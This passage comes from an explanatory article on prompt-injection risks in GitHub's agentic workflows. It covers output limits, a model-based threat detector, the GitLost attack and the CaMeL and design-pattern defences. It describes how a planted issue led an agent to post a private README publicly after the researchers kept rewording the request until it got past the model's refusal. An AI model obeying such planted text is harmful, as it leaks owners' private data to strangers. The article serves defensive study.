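GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs" and limits how many an agent can make per run, so a hijacked agent cannot flood a project with comments. By default, an agent can request one new issue, one comment and one pull request per run, if the maintainer has permitted those kinds of change. It can also make five requests for labels, with up to ten labels in each.

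But the maintainer can also permit requests with serious consequences. One type, which GitHub calls experimental, merges a pull request once certain conditions hold. Another approves a workflow run that GitHub has held for approval. A maintainer who enabled that one would let a model make a decision that GitHub normally reserves for a person with write access. The word "safe" describes how a request is passed on and who carries it out, so a request can pass the checks and still merge bad code.

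InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the protections also do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly. The compiler's strict mode, on by default, refuses direct write permissions. A custom job receives the agent's text and does whatever the maintainer has programmed it to do. If the job pastes that text into a shell script, it recreates the flaw in the bug-report log, with the model's output in place of the visitor's title.

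Proposed code changes are harder to isolate than labels, because the component that prepares them holds a GitHub token and has to work with folders that the agent can write to. GitHub lists the risk that an agent will plant misleading settings in those folders, so it restricts where the component looks and which settings it trusts. GitHub accepts that the agent still controls the content of the change, and recommends branch protection and review.

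Because GitHub applies the requests only after the agent has stopped, the agent cannot open a pull request, see the project's checks fail and correct the code in the same run. It can make one request conditional on another succeeding, but it has to set that condition in advance.

### A second model as a detector

The threat-detection job gives the agent's requests and code changes to a model that cannot write to the repository, with instructions to look for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model returns a yes or no for each of the three dangers, with reasons, and a single yes stops the run before anything changes. The run also stops if the detector fails.

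Flagged output sometimes still becomes a pull request. In July 2026, a pull request in the project's own repository carried a notice that detection had flagged it in "warn mode" and that a person had to review it before any further automation. The stated reason was an agent failure, so the flag may have reflected a malfunction rather than a suspected attack.

By default, the detector uses the same kind of model as the agent and reads output that an attacker may have shaped, so an injection that fools the agent may also fool the detector. The detector may still catch an attack that the agent missed, because it reads the request in a different setting, with instructions to be suspicious. Maintainers can also add conventional scanners, which do not follow instructions in the text they scan, to the same job. The detector is best treated as an extra chance to catch a bad request that the fixed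 limits would have allowed.

### GitLost: a permitted comment with private contents

The same month, Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, published an attack on a workflow of this kind. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and body and replied using the comment tool, but it could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

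Levi's team wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting. It included a request for the contents of README files from more than one repository. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched one README from a public repository and one from a private repository, and posted both in a public comment.

The model had refused earlier versions of the request, but Levi kept varying the text until a small change in wording got past the refusal. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration, so no other organisation lost data.

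Fixed checks would let such a comment through. The workflow existed to post comments, and this was a single comment in the correct form, on the issue that had started the run. The repository check looks at where a comment is going, and this destination was permitted. The masking step had no secret value to match, because a README is not a credential. The firewall did not apply either, because the text left through GitHub. The only remaining protection was a model's judgement, either the agent's or the detector's.

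GitHub had anticipated part of this. It acknowledges in its specification that an agent may stay within every limit and still produce content that looks legitimate but is unsuitable. It suggests monitoring and periodic review, but these would come too late if the agent had already published a private file.

#### The permission that made it possible

The harm came from the agent's read access to private repositories. GitHub explains that an agent can read other repositories only if the maintainer supplies a personal access token that covers them. This token is a credential that carries a user's own access. Without it, the same injection could have published only what was already public. The workflow had all three properties in the Agents Rule of Two, which would have called for a person to approve the comment.

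Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights describes a misconfigured workflow. Expert Insights' description is more accurate, because the attack depended on access that somebody had to add. Letting an agent read more repositories adds little danger only if nothing it writes reaches people who aren't allowed to read those repositories. A maintainer could reasonably overlook that condition, because GitHub presents read-only permissions as a main safeguard.

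Noma recommends giving agents the minimum permissions, restricting what they can post in public and keeping strangers' text separate from instructions, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma also suggests sanitising the input. Limiting the token's permissions would have been the most reliable of these measures. Sanitising would probably have done little against a request in plain English.

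#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. Levi proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when the news broke and did not answer questions from The Register.

A more useful control has since appeared in GitHub's specification. According to the 1 October version, which lists the exposure of private data in public places as a separate threat, the gateway restricts such flows by default. Maintainers can opt out, except in strict mode. The specification describes this default as applying to private workflows, whereas Noma's workflow ran in a public repository. However, a code change merged on 12 July refers to a related setting, `forcePublicRepos`, which suggests that GitHub also confines some workflows to public repositories.

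GitHub does not link these controls to GitLost. In March, four months before Levi's post, it had promised rules based on public and private visibility, so the controls may already have been in development. They contradict the claim in some news reports that no code can fix the problem. Code can keep private text out of a public comment, even though it cannot guarantee that the model will refuse the request.

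### Designs that separate plans from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues set out the principle behind GitHub's design a year earlier, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six ways to build narrower agents that can.

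In one pattern, the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. In another, it commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside, so an injection cannot add a call, although it may still change a call's inputs. In a third, one model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. GitHub's label workflow follows the principle fairly well, because the stranger's text can influence only the choice among three labels. The GitLost workflow did not follow it, because the agent could decide to read a private file after reading the stranger's issue.

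The paper also considers a software engineering agent that needs to use a third-party library. In the most secure version of the design, a model without tools reads the library's documentation and reduces it to a strict list of functions, with tight limits on the length of their names. The coding agent sees only that list, so an injection would have to survive the conversion to reach it. The drawback is that the coding agent never sees the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

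#### How CaMeL tracks data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that goes further by recording where each piece of data came from. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. To extract something from an email or a web page, the program calls a second model, which has no tools and returns a value.

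Even when the program is fixed in advance, an attacker can still change the data it uses. If the user asks the agent to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address without adding a step. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its source and who may read it. These labels carry over to anything the program computes from that value. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a security policy and can refuse the call or ask the user.

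CaMeL could have stopped GitLost at two points. A program written from the maintainer's instructions alone would have had no step for opening a private README. If the program had legitimately included such a step, the README's text would have carried a label limiting its readers to members of the organisation, and a suitable policy would have blocked that text from a public comment. GitHub's restriction on private-to-public flows is a coarser form of the second check, based on the visibility of repositories instead of the history of each value.

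On AgentDojo, the simulated benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL and nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system in a typical task. The guarantee covers only what the policies forbid. Someone has to write those policies, and a badly written one can still permit a leak.

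A loss of seven percentage points is modest for this kind of guarantee, but it tells us little about coding agents. AgentDojo's tasks involve email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and in many of them a planner can work out the steps from the request alone. A coding agent often can't, because it has to run a test, read the error message and decide what to do next. The error may contain text that a stranger wrote, and a planner that never sees it has little basis for choosing the next step. Such a planner also couldn't follow the set-up notes in an unfamiliar repository, because the steps are in the notes.

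CaMeL also does not stop untrusted text from misleading the model that reads it. If that model reviews a pull request and wrongly reports that the code is sound, the program passes on that answer with accurate labels. The planted flaw that Claude missed in the *GitInject* experiments could therefore get past a reviewer built this way, unless the project's policy treated the verdict as untrusted and required a person to check it.
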